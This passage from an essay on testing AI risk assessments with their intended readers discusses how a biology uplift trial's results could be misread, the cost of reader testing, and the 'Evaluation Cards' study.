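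The other trial found a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They worked on computers, not at a laboratory bench. The title includes the Latin phrase "in silico" for this, but the abstract refers only to "biological tasks previously reserved for trained practitioners". An official who doesn't know the phrase could conclude that AI lets beginners do dangerous laboratory work, which this trial didn't test. The third check would put "on a computer" in the same sentence as the 4.16.

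### What testing costs and who skips it

Interviewing twenty readers from one audience for 45 minutes each takes 15 hours, so four audiences take 60 hours, plus time for pilots, scoring and rewriting. Four interviewers could do the interviews in a week. An online comparison with 412 readers would cost about $4,100 in fees at the $10 per reader that Budescu and colleagues paid in their 2009 study, and more at today's prices. Recruiting officials and executives will often be harder than paying for the test. A minister is unlikely to give up 45 minutes, but an adviser who writes the minister's briefings might, and the adviser's misreading would do as much harm.

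A team with only a day can still show the summary to three people from each audience. A sentence that misleads half of an audience has an 88 per cent chance of misleading at least one of the three.

Testing an assessment on its intended readers seems to be rare. The large AI assessments describe reviews by people who already know the subject, such as government nominees and fellow panel members.

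*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary readers. Its cards present AI test results in one mode for researchers and another for policy readers, and the team interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists about what such people need. But an interview about needs would not reveal whether someone who approves of the policy mode misreads a score in it. The leaflet guideline would exclude most of the interviewees from a test, as it excludes doctors, nurses and pharmacists.
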